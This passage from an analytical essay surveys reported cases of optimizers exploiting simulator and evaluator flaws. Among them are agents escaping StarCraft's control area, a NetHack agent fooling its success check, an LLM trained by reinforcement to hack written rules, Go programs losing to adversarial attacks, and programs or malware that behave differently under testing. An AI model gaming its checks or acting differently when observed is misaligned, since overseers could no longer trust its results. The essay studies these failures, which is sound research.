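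The energy involved can be estimated if the upward push acts like a spring of stiffness *k*. A cell moving down at speed *v* can travel a distance *vh* into the ground during a step of length *h* before the program detects the contact. It has lost no speed by then, but the spring is already compressed and can add up to

½*k*(*vh*)²

to the cell's energy on the way out. A step ten times as long gives a hundred times as much free energy. Because the number of cells set the step length, evolution could enlarge the simulator's error by changing the body.

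The rule for choosing the time step worked as its designers intended, so this was a modelling gap, which they had accepted for the sake of speed. The team raised the minimum body size, which ruled out the offending bodies, and increased damping at the ground, which removed the free energy. They also adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce sinking, the only one of the three changes that addressed the error itself. Lehman and colleagues show inchworm-like and galloping gaits from the same system, but they don't say whether these evolved before or after the patches.

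The video game NERO fits the careless implementation explanation better than any other case in the collection. Its players train robots that evolve during play, and they place walls to teach the robots to steer around obstacles. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

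Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment also had a plain coding error. He evolved software to brake aircraft that land on a carrier by hooking a cable. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the program to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and a violent stop scored as a gentle one. Lehman and colleagues report no patch or later search. Feldt used the experience to argue for using evolution to test software.

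### Patches that did not end the matter

William Punch worked with physicists to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something like the hollow cages known as buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the energy between atoms. The search returned a solution with every atom at the same point, so the physicists changed the model to forbid this. The next search returned another solution with an excellent score, but it broke a different physical law, and the physicists then left the collaboration.

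Lehman and colleagues don't give the formula, so the cause could have been a coding error. But a standard textbook formula shows how a correct program could produce the first result. The Buckingham potential gives the energy of two atoms at distance *r* as

*A*e^(−*Br*) − *C*/*r*⁶,

where *A*, *B* and *C* are positive constants fitted to measurements. It works well at ordinary distances. As *r* approaches zero, however, the repulsive first term never exceeds *A*, while the attractive second term grows without limit. The lowest possible energy therefore belongs to atoms on top of each other. Vetting a model against known materials would not reveal this, because no known material has atoms that close together. Forbidding small distances would also leave untouched any other arrangement that nobody had measured.

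Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop mutations from speeding up copying in the self-copying programs he was studying. In the first, his system measured each mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared.

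The test environment was in effect a model of the normal one, with a gap: its inputs were fixed. Ofria closed the gap by drawing the test inputs from the same distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but the programs then evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. If a program performs a task with probability *p*, it passes a single test with probability 1 − *p* and later benefits with probability *p*. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, which is the example Lehman and colleagues give.

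By this stage the test matched normal conditions, so the weakness came from relying on one measurement and no longer from the model. Ofria's final fix was to drop the test and track actual copying rates along each line of descent, removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This is possible only where the real system is easy to measure, as it was here because the real system was itself a program.

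### Hide-and-seek

The longest sequence in either collection comes from Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders had a head start. The physics came from MuJoCo, an engine widely used in robotics research.

In early versions of the hide-and-seek environment, the floor had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders always won by picking up a wall and running backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The program had no error, since nobody had specified a boundary. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues concede that this episode could equally count as a faulty reward.

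Training then produced the sort of play the researchers wanted, with each side countering the other's strategies. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the paper on the experiment, reports up to six distinct strategies. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were using objects to protect themselves. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the obstacles. Later, the seekers learned to climb from a ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter.

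Surfing works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the program allows this whether or not the agent is on the ground. A person standing on a box cannot do the same, because to push herself forward she must push the box backward with her feet, and the two forces cancel for the pair. The simulator applies no such opposing force, so a force *F* accelerates an agent of mass *m* and a box of mass *M* together at *F*/(*m* + *M*), reduced by friction with the floor. The rule for moving agents worked as designed, so this was a modelling gap, although Dharna and colleagues call it a bug.

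The hiders also found an exploit. They could force a ramp through the wall, where the seekers couldn't reach it, by pushing it into a corner of the play area at the right angle. The cause was how MuJoCo handles contact between objects. Dharna and colleagues don't say whether the code departed from its specification, so this could be a coding error or an approximation.

The case favours the systematic reading, because after a patch fixed one fault, the agents exploited two unrelated ones. A gap can also stay hidden for a long time. The seekers needed roughly 100 million episodes to learn to use ramps, and surfing came later still, so a team that stopped at 100 million would have seen no sign of it. The paper reports that scale was critical to whether agents progressed through the strategies at all.

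The researchers also varied the environment at random during training, which resembles Jakobi's remedy for exploits. Randomising helps only if it varies the flawed feature. It didn't prevent surfing, presumably because the rule about forces was the same in every version.

Still, Dharna and colleagues record a repair only for running away, not for surfing or the ramps, so this was not a long series of patches. Someone who blames careless implementation can fairly reply that three faults are few and that nobody has shown there was a fourth.

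### Faults around a game

Some faults are in the wrapper, the program that connects learning agents to an existing game. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, designed by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, is a set of small battles in the game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. The fault was in its reward, which agents earned by damaging the enemy. Some enemy units regenerate their shields, as the game intends, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and then shoot them down again.

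In another experiment, rewards rose steadily and training seemed to be going well. The researchers then watched the battles and saw that the agents were leaving the area where the wrapper let them control their units. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought fairly well. The team changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues don't report what the agents did next.

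They present the escape as happening after the team had patched the shield exploit, but that order is uncertain. Samvelyan supplied the story about shields and Jakob Foerster the one about escaping. Foerster places his in the first experiments without reward shaping, meaning without extra rewards for intermediate progress such as damage, so the agents that ran away may never have had a shield exploit available to them.

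Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, using additional rewards derived from a language model. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down, and it was recorded as succeeding in 40% of attempts without leaving the first level. The agent killed and ate a yellow mould there, which made it hallucinate, so nearby monsters appeared as other creatures. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle.

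NetHack was behaving correctly, so this is a faulty check rather than a simulator exploit. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick in the same environment. Klissarov and colleagues speculate that their agent explored more deeply, which would support the prediction that stronger search finds exploits that weaker search misses. However, the rewards also differed in this comparison.

### Q*bert: game, port or emulator?

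In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained agents to play Atari games with evolution strategies, a decades-old form of evolutionary algorithm. In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. In one of the two exploits that Lehman and colleagues describe, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it. Because of a bug that people already knew about, the agent collected the points for the kill without losing a life. It repeated this until the run reached its limit of 100,000 frames.

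The other exploit was new. After a particular sequence of moves, the agent completed the first level, but the game didn't advance. The platforms blinked, and the agent gained points rapidly as it wandered. The best reported score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly.

It is not established whether the fault is in the original arcade game, the version rewritten for Atari's home console (the port), or the emulator that runs the port on a modern computer. Lehman and colleagues call both exploits bugs in the game, but they say that the cause of the second is unknown and that the game's original developers had not heard of it. Those developers had made a different version, so their unfamiliarity with the exploit is little evidence about the port and none about the emulator.

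Replaying the agent's exact inputs on an original console would mostly settle whether the agent exploited the game or the emulator. If the platforms blink there too, it exploited the game; if they don't, and the starting state and timing match, the emulator is at fault. Using an independently written emulator would be easier, though two emulators can share an approximation. Until somebody reports such a test, Q\*bert is not evidence for either reading, although people often cite it as a simulator exploit.

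### Outcomes

| Case | Source of the advantage | Patch | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Euler method too coarse for fast motion | Yes, probably a new integrator | Lawful movement |
| Sims's jumpers | Coding error in collisions | Yes | Lawful movement |
| Soft robots | Time step that depended on body size | Three changes | Unclear |
| NERO | Bug in the game engine | Loophole closed | Robots walked round walls |
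| Aircraft braking | Numerical overflow | Not on record | Not on record |
| Carbon atoms | Energy model wrong in extreme cases | Overlapping atoms forbidden | New exploit, then the project ended |
| Self-copying programs | Fixed inputs in the test | Random inputs, then direct tracking | New evasion, then success |
| Hide-and-seek, running away | Floor without an edge | Walls and a penalty | Intended play, then two new exploits |
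| Hide-and-seek, surfing and ramps | Force without footing; contact physics | Not on record | Not on record |
| StarCraft | Wrapper handed over control | New boundary logic | Not on record |
| Q\*bert | Not established | Not on record | Not on record |

Five projects have a clear record of what followed a patch, counting Sims's two faults as one project. In two of them the behaviour became lawful, and in the other three the search found something new to exploit. These numbers don't establish a rate.

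A team that wants a walking robot patches its simulator until the robot appears to walk properly, and then publishes. Its report therefore ends with physically lawful behaviour even if the last search missed some exploits. The carbon project ended differently only because the physicists gave up. Since almost any completed project would end as Sims's did, his result is weaker evidence than it first appears that exploits come from careless implementation.

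### The missing denominator

Selection also affects which projects appear. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Conspicuous exploits are also more likely to be reported, because a researcher notices a robot that climbs a vertical wall but may well miss one that walks slightly too fast.

Faults that don't raise the score are also easy to overlook. Lehman and colleagues describe one in a robot-arm simulator, where a programming change had disabled the main motor. The evolved controllers still reached their targets by swinging the elbow and letting inertia turn the arm. The researchers found the fault because evolution was taking five times as long as before. A fault that had no effect on the score would probably have gone unnoticed, yet someone who doubts that simulator faults usually raise scores would expect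 most faults to be of this kind.

Other pressures keep exploits from being reported. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers conventionally present the final successful experiment as if it were the only one, and that researchers treat a bug found along the way as a nuisance. Many exploits must have gone unpublished, so the true frequency could be higher or lower than the collections suggest.

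Both teams nonetheless draw conclusions about frequency. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". Dharna and colleagues write that creativity and "even mischief" are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. These statements deserve some weight because they come from people with long experience, but the collections can't support them. The earlier call would have produced the same collection whether its 90 submissions came from 900 projects, a rate of one in ten, or from 90,000, a rate of one in a thousand. The claims also cover every kind of surprise, not only simulator exploits, and Lehman and colleagues think that badly chosen scores are the most common source.

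They propose surveying how often researchers are surprised, perhaps backed by physiological measurements taken while the researchers work. Surprise is the wrong measure for the present question because experienced researchers expect exploits and may not be surprised by them, while a newcomer may be startled by a physically valid gait.

To calculate how often searches find exploits, reviewers would need a complete list of searches, such as every training run on one simulator over a year, fixed before anybody looked at the results. They would need a definition of an exploit that they could apply without knowing which explanation each case supported. They would have to check the best policy from every run, including the runs that looked normal, against the real system or a much more accurate simulation. They would also need to know how much search each run involved, since the hide-and-seek agents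 were not yet surfing at 100 million episodes.

After each patch, the researchers would have to repeat the search at full strength several times and report the runs that found nothing. If *n* independent searches find no exploit, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one will is about 3/*n*. After thirty clean searches, that limit is still about one in ten, and lowering it to one in a hundred would take about three hundred.

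## Repeated trials: patch the exploit and search again

Four research groups have carried out part of this procedure, blocking what a search had found and then running the search again. One group used a simulator of a physical system. The other three looked for weaknesses in a computer-controlled hockey goalkeeper, written regulations and a program that plays Go. Those weaknesses aren't strictly simulator exploits, because the fault lies in the target and not in a simulation of it. But these three groups also studied what a search finds after its last success is blocked, and they ran longer series of searches or measured the results more precisely.

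The answer depends on both how many new exploits turn up after patching and how far they outscore the best legitimate solution. A simulator might keep yielding new exploits for years, but most engineers would call it fixed if each beat that solution by only a hundredth of a percent. Another might contain only two exploits, with the one found after the patch raising the score more than the first did.

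### Floating solar panels

A flat solar panel in Boston collects little energy early and late in the day, when sunlight strikes it at a shallow angle. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, looked for folded structures that collect more over one midsummer day. A language model rewrites a short program that generates a shape, trying to raise the shape's score, and builds on the versions that do well. The score comes from an optics program that Bernardi and colleagues wrote for a 2012 study of such structures. Every six simulated minutes, the optics program traces a ray from the centre of each small patch of panel towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, it counts the patch as shaded.

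Before searching, the team had a coding agent check this program and corrected the small errors it found, including one in the refraction formula for reflected light. The search still found exploits in the corrected program.

The first designs collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel, but some of their panels hung in mid-air. This was a modelling gap, because the program modelled light but not gravity. The coding agent wrote a check that starts from the panels touching the ground, moves across shared corners and penalises any structure with panels it cannot reach. The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The shadow test did not detect surfaces that close together, so several panels could collect the same light. Ray tracers often ignore hits very near a ray's starting point to stop a surface from shading itself, and a tolerance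 of that kind may have been the cause. The search also pushed panels outside the permitted box, where they were never shaded.

After the patches, the best accepted design yields 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel, down from about four times before. The design, a cavity that opens to the south, yields 2,331 milliwatt-hours in the simulated day, and the flat panel yields 1,012. The cavity yields 2.9% more than an open cube with the same panel area that Bernardi and colleagues designed by hand, which yields 2,265.

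Brenner and colleagues relied on the coding agent and a human expert to tell real improvements from exploits. They don't report using a second optics program or building a physical model, and they don't say how many rounds of patching they needed. Conservation of energy still allows a rough independent check, because no structure can absorb more direct sunlight than enters its box. For a cube-shaped box, the paper's sunlight formula gives a ceiling of about 2,600 milliwatt-hours, or 2.6 times the flat panel's figure, and the accepted designs are below it.

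If the fourfold figure refers to daily energy from a box of the same proportions, the floating designs scored well above the limit set by the light the box receives, so their lack of support can't have been the only problem. Hanging the panels from thin wires would not raise that limit. Either panels outside the box or errors in the optics must have been inflating the score unnoticed.

The ceiling depends on the box being as tall as it is wide. The paper gives the base as 20 metres, but it gives the height as 10 metres in one place and 20 in another. A height of 10 metres would lower the ceiling to about 1,900, below the accepted designs' values. The 20-metre height is more likely, since the cube has to fit inside the box. The units are also inconsistent, because the same formula applied to the reported energies gives a base about 3.5 centimetres across.

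Such a ceiling catches gross exploits but not an error of a few percent, and the claimed improvement over the cube is only 2.9%. Another accepted design, a dense grid that the paper calls a tilted waffle, has partitions about 1.75 millimetres apart, worryingly close to the sub-millimetre gaps at which the shadow test had failed. However, it scores slightly less than the cavity despite being allowed much more panel area. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to the panels shading one another, an effect that a serious leak in the shadow test would have hidden.

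The patches (the support check, penalties for overlap and firmer limits on position) all forbid certain shapes without repairing the ray tracer, so an allowed shape could still gain a little from the same fault. Rerunning the winning designs with the panels divided into much smaller pieces, and then in an independent ray tracer, would show whether the 2.9% is real. Until somebody does this, we know that patching removed the large exploits but not whether any small ones remain.

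### Why repeated finds do not mean that the supply has run out

Brenner and colleagues stopped patching when the designs looked right. A more systematic team might run the search many times and stop once it kept finding the same few exploits. Electronic Arts, which makes the ice hockey game NHL 26, has published figures that show the problem with this stopping rule.

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to score one on one against the game's goalkeeper. The agents used the same controls as a human player, with limits on reaction speed, so that a person could copy whatever they learned. Twenty ordinary runs, each from a different random start, produced only two strategies. Nine runs ended in a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven in a backhand from the right.

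The *Good-Turing estimate* is a standard way to judge from such data whether anything remains to be found. The chance that the next find is of a new kind is roughly the share of finds so far whose kind has been seen exactly once. If a birdwatcher has logged 20 birds and 5 of them are the only ones of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5 in 20.

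The reasoning is simple. Take any one of the 20 birds and ask whether it would have been new to somebody who had seen the other 19. It would have been if it was the only one of its species, so the share of such birds is the rate at which a single sighting adds something new to the rest. In symbols, suppose a run finds a given strategy with probability *p*. The chance that *N* − 1 runs miss it and the next run finds it is

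*p*(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1).

The chance that a strategy turns up exactly once in *N* runs is *N* times the chance that it turns up only on the last run, because the single success can fall on any of the *N* runs. If we add these chances over all strategies and divide by *N*, we find that the share of finds seen once equals, on average, the chance that the last run produces a new strategy.

In the hockey runs, no strategy appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that another run would find a new one is 0 out of 20. Fuchs and colleagues then trained agents one after another, withholding the reward for any goal scored with the same type of shot as an earlier agent's and from within two metres of the same spot. Over ten rounds, the agents still found eight new strategies, along with the two familiar ones.

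The small number of runs explains a little of this. If all the other strategies together had turned up in 10% of ordinary runs, twenty runs would still have missed every one of them about 12% of the time. The main reason is that the estimate measures only the chance that another run of the same search, on the same unpatched game, will find something new. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on the highest-reward behaviour it finds, so ordinary runs may hardly ever end on a strategy that scores slightly less often. Once somebody blocks the two most common strategies, the search has to settle on something else. An estimate of zero before a patch therefore gives no information about what the search will find after it.

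The estimate is no more useful for the rounds that withheld rewards, because they count a strategy only if it differs from all the earlier ones. Every strategy therefore appears once, and the formula always gives 100%. How often a round fails is more informative. In one experiment, which ran for 30 rounds over 48 hours, Fuchs and colleagues kept a strategy only if it scored on at least 10% of attempts. All of the first ten rounds produced a strategy that met this threshold, as did six of the next ten and three of the last ten, for a total of 19. If the yield kept halving every ten rounds, about three more strategies would remain to be found.

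That forecast holds at best for one algorithm with one training budget. Fuchs and colleagues point out that a failed round may only mean that the agent got stuck, so they leave its strategy available in later rounds. They stopped the experiment by hand after the thirtieth round because finds had become rare, although that round had produced another strategy.

The 10% threshold also discards most of the information about payoff, because a strategy that scores on 15% of attempts counts the same as one that scores on 85%. As more rounds fell below the threshold, the typical payoff must have fallen too. There may be far more than 19 weak strategies.

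Any count also depends on what qualifies as a different strategy. Ignoring the type of shot would merge some of the 19. The method can also count the same habit twice. One agent learned to shoot from either of two places, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots were outside the two-metre circle around their average, so later agents could still earn rewards for those shots. Some agents scored without shooting. Because of a coding error, the first version of the method recorded a strategy only when there was a shot, so it could not block these goals.

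Not every strategy is an exploit. When Fuchs and colleagues first showed their results to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found and that were still in the older version of the game. The others may include reasonable ways to score, and only a designer can say which. For a physics simulator, this is easier to judge in principle, because comparison with the real system can settle it.

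The two experiments that withheld rewards found mostly similar strategies, but in a different order. If an exploit doesn't reappear after a repair, the search may therefore have missed it. Replaying the old agent can't confirm the repair either, because a slight change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make the agent fail even if the weakness remains. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that human testers still have to imitate the old strategy against the repaired goalkeeper.

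### A hundred rounds against written rules

The longest series of patches comes from experiments on regulations. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns by reinforcement to write plans that score well under a set of rules. Many of the rules are real ones as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. For example, a traveller might earn points for every dollar saved on air fares and lose some when the airline applies a penalty. Another language model identifies the actions in each plan, works out their consequences from a written description and awards the points. It also turns each successful loophole into a new written rule that serves as a patch in the next round.

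Most of the experiments lasted ten rounds, but Liu and colleagues extended five of them to a hundred:

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round of best score | Pass rate in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

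Finding more loopholes did not always lead to a better plan. For airline tickets, the model wrote its best plan before any loophole was patched, and none of the next 99 rounds beat it, although the list of loopholes grew to 65. Credit cards followed nearly the same pattern. Liu and colleagues say that scores levelled off early, which is true of these two runs and the drug patent run. But the procurement run peaked halfway through, and the basketball run peaked after about a third of its rounds.

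The reward encouraged the model to keep producing weaker loopholes, because a plan that complied with every patch earned at least half a point even if it scored no better than earlier plans. The two readings differ on whether those loopholes still earned a higher reward than honest compliance would have. This is unclear because the long runs include no honest plan for comparison.

The zeros in the last column are weak evidence that the exploits had run out. No plan passed in the final round in four of the five cases, but each of those rounds probably had only six plans, since the shorter experiments used six per round and 17% is one in six. Six failures are compatible with a true pass rate of nearly 40%.

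Using a language model as the simulator weakens the evidence further. If a conventional simulator gives a suspicious score, someone can rerun it, find the line of code responsible and check whether it departs from the design. A language model's misjudgement can't be traced to a line of code, so when the model assumes a plan has an effect that the written description doesn't support, the result looks the same as one caused by a genuine gap in the rules.

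To address this problem, Liu and colleagues had human annotators check how the simulator translated plans into actions, and 115 of their 128 judgements accepted the translation. This check covers only the first step, before the simulator works out consequences and points. The team also asked the plan-writing model which of two plans would score higher, and it was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the loopholes are in the rules and not in the simulator's preferences. The inference is weak because training can favour behaviour that the trained system cannot predict or explain, as evolution did with Sims's swimmers.

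Patches written in words raise a separate difficulty, because a written prohibition covers only what its reader takes it to cover, while a repaired collision routine applies to every collision. Many of the patches addressed a visible feature of a plan without fixing the mechanism behind it, and Liu and colleagues found that later plans often kept the old exploit while sounding more compliant. The five runs produced 219 listed loopholes, but nobody knows how many distinct mechanisms these represent. Counting is also hard because one plan can match several amendments, as when a single airline plan matched nine of the ten in the benchmark's list for those rules.

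These results fit Yudkowsky's argument about patches that forbid symptoms, though that argument is weaker where programmers repair the physics. Heavier penalties worked no better in the ten-round experiments. Multiplying the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20 made the model take longer to find its first loophole, but it still found most of the known ones.

### Successive attacks on a Go program

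The work on Go measures payoff most clearly, because every attack has a win rate. KataGo is a program that learned Go by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human. Its neural network estimates who is winning and suggests moves, and a tree search then looks ahead. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined for each move. KataGo is already superhuman with somewhere between 64 and 128 visits. The rules of Go are exact, so the imperfect model is the network's evaluation of a position.

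Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned to trick KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the opponent was then ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Without tree search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. The team then added a rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

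Researchers repeated the attack against the patched program. The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones that the network wrongly rated as safe, then captured the ring. The attacker won 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72% against an unpatched KataGo with ten million visits, although human amateurs beat the attacker easily.

The ring attack, which appeared after the patch, was much more valuable than the passing attack, because the passing attack worked only against KataGo with little or no search. The ring attack also took more computing power to train, up to 14% of what was used to train KataGo, compared with 0.13% for the passing attack. A search that stops at its first success finds an exploit that is easy to reach, but not necessarily the most valuable one. For this reason alone, an exploit found after a patch can be more valuable than the one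 the patch removed.

The ring attack also worked against several Go programs by other teams. Timbers and colleagues separately used a similar method to beat a private copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is "not merely an implementation bug". This is good evidence that the weakness isn't just a mistake in KataGo's code, though the programs learn in very similar ways.

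KataGo's developer began to add ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the improved program and two further defences. In one, they trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attacks beat every defence:

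| Defence | Attack that followed | Attacker's win rate (visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Ring capture | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 91% (512) |
| Same | New form of ring | 65% (4,096) |
| More positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 42% (65,536) |
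| Same | Long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Transformer network | Ring on a crowded board | 78% (65,536) |

The attacks have many variants but only three broad types: the passing trick, the gift of two stones and the ring. Whether the supply looks inexhaustible or nearly exhausted depends on whether one counts variants or types. A human who has learned to defend against one ring can handle the others with little extra difficulty. The trained networks did not generalise in this way. After nine rounds, the defender beat all eight earlier attackers but still lost to new ones.

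The exploits became less effective in some cases but not in others. The separately trained attacker, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The final attacker of the nine-round series won 42% even at 65,536 visits. An equally weak player without an exploit would win almost no games, so by that standard exploits still worked very well after every patch.

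Tseng and colleagues also reported that, across the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Blocking a known attack took little computing power, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. This gives some support to sceptics of the systematic reading. If exploits take more computing power to find with each round, an ordinary search that isn't looking for them may stop running into them well before they have all been patched.

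The transformer's defeat rules out the simple explanation that only convolutional networks fail to detect large rings. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines both designs. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable to some ring positions.

The passing trick is the only one of these weaknesses that a patch provably removed. Wang and colleagues could state exactly when passing is safe and write that rule into the program. Nobody has given KataGo an equally exact rule for rings, so its developer could only supply examples and hope that the network would learn the right behaviour. A fault in a hand-written simulator is more like the passing trick if a programmer can prove a bound on it, and more like the ring weakness if nobody can state the correct behaviour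 in full.

A patch can also create a new weakness. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a contest over several generations between programs that attack robot software and programs that defend it, using a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. New attacks defeated earlier defences, new defences reversed some of those losses, and some failures persisted throughout. By the fifth and sixth generations, attacks had begun to target the newest defence itself. Such an exploit would add to the number found after a patch without showing that the original program had another gap.

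Wang and colleagues controlled for this by testing the ring attacker, which had trained against the patched KataGo, against the unpatched version too. It won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, so the weakness predated the patch. The same control would work for a physics simulator. Researchers would run each new exploit in the version from before the last patch, and count it as a further gap only if it also worked there.

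## Defect measurements in emulators, physics engines and other software

A search in a simulator finds only the faults that raise its score, so even a long series of patches is weak evidence of how many faults the program has. Engineers who test emulators and physics engines look for faults directly, whether or not a search could exploit them. Their counts are evidence about the implementation reading's claims that coding errors are few and that patching eventually removes them all.

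The main method for emulators is *differential testing*. The tester gives the same input to two implementations of the same specification and compares the outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand, because a difference means either that one implementation is wrong or that the specification allows both results. The method misses any fault that both implementations share. It suits emulators well because one implementation can be the real processor.

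### Emulators against real processors

*Testing CPU emulators* (Martignoni, Paleari and colleagues, 2009) introduced this kind of test for Intel's x86 processors. Fresi Roglia, one of the team, describes the tool, EmuFuzzer, in more detail in his doctoral thesis, *Threats on Real, Emulated and Virtualized Intel x86 Machine Code Execution* (2010). EmuFuzzer starts a small test program in the emulator, copies the registers and memory to a physical processor, and runs the same instruction on both. It then compares the resulting registers, memory and any errors raised.

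There are far too many possible x86 instructions to test them all, and their lengths vary, so EmuFuzzer uses the physical processor to find where an instruction ends. It puts the first byte of a candidate at the very end of a readable region of memory and the remaining bytes in a region the processor isn't allowed to access. If the processor tries to read from the second region, the instruction must be longer than one byte, so EmuFuzzer tries again with two bytes in the readable region, and so on. It then changes individual bytes to find which ones hold the number the instruction works on. EmuFuzzer uses 56 tests to cover one addition instruction for which that number has 65,536 possible values.

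None of the four programs that the team tested matched the processor. The table gives the number of opcodes (the codes that identify an operation) that left a wrong value in each part of the processor:

| Where the values differed | QEMU | Valgrind | Pin | BOCHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status flags | 39 | 13 | 22 | 2 |
| General-purpose registers | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Floating-point unit | 179 | 157 | 0 | 71 |

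Some of the differences were clearly coding errors, such as instructions that froze QEMU. But the table sorts differences by symptom rather than cause, and some have causes other than coding errors. Intel's manuals leave certain side effects undefined, so an emulator can follow the manual exactly and still differ from the chip. Valgrind is also designed to use 64-bit arithmetic where Intel's older floating-point unit uses 80-bit, which probably explains many of Valgrind's 157 entries in the table.

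The reference documentation can also be wrong. In *Design and Testing of a CPU Emulator*, Forin and Liu (2009) tested their x86 emulator against hardware and found processor behaviour that the published documentation omitted or described wrongly.

ARM, whose designs are in most phones, publishes its specification in a form that a program can read. Testers can therefore sort the differences by cause. The next table compares QEMU with real ARM boards, first on instructions that ordinary programs can run and then on code with the privileges of an operating system:

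| | Ordinary programs (QEMU 5.1.0, four boards) | Operating-system code (QEMU 7.2.0, two boards) |
|---|---|---|
| Bit patterns tested | 2,774,649 | 2,647,465 |
| Patterns that behaved differently | 171,858 | 60,630 |
| Cause: bugs | 584 | 1,100 |
| Cause: behaviour the specification leaves open | 171,274 | 33,077 |
| Cause: other, such as different starting values | 0 | 26,453 |

The 584 patterns in the middle column come from four bugs in QEMU, all of which its developers confirmed and fixed. The 1,100 patterns in the right-hand column come from three more QEMU bugs and one bug in each board. On one board, an instruction that the manual allows a chip to ignore causes an error instead.

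Coding errors account for between 0.3% and 1.8% of the differing bit patterns. The share is larger if one counts instruction formats, each of which covers many patterns. Coding errors affect 11 of the 531 formats that differed for ordinary programs (2%) and 133 of the 606 that differed for operating-system code (22%).

The typical open case is an instruction that loads a value into a register and also writes an updated address to the same register, which cannot hold both. ARM's manual labels the outcome "UNPREDICTABLE" and leaves it to each chip designer. In one such case, real boards reject the instruction as illegal, while software built on QEMU tries to run it. QEMU complies with the specification here but still differs from the board, so this is a modelling gap. Unlike a gap in a robot simulator, a programmer could close it completely by copying the board's behaviour, though the copy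 might then be wrong for another chip.

These results are good evidence for the systematic reading's existence claim, and they also suggest that a mature emulator has few coding errors in its handling of single instructions. They are poor evidence that a game-playing agent would ever benefit from these differences. Such an agent chooses button presses, not processor instructions, and the tools that turn source code into machine code avoid patterns with undefined results. The agent could reach these differences only if it first found a flaw that let it write its own machine code into memory. Tests of single instructions also don't cover the timing and graphics hardware that a console emulator must reproduce, so they don't help to explain the blinking platforms in Q\*bert.

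Malware authors write their own instructions, so they can exploit differences between emulators and real devices. Analysts often run suspicious software in an emulator to see what it does. Android test apps that used a set of instructions that expose these differences correctly distinguished an emulator from twelve phone models. A malicious app could do the same and behave harmlessly whenever it detected an emulator, much as Ofria's self-copying programs stopped copying when they received the test inputs.

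### Physics engines

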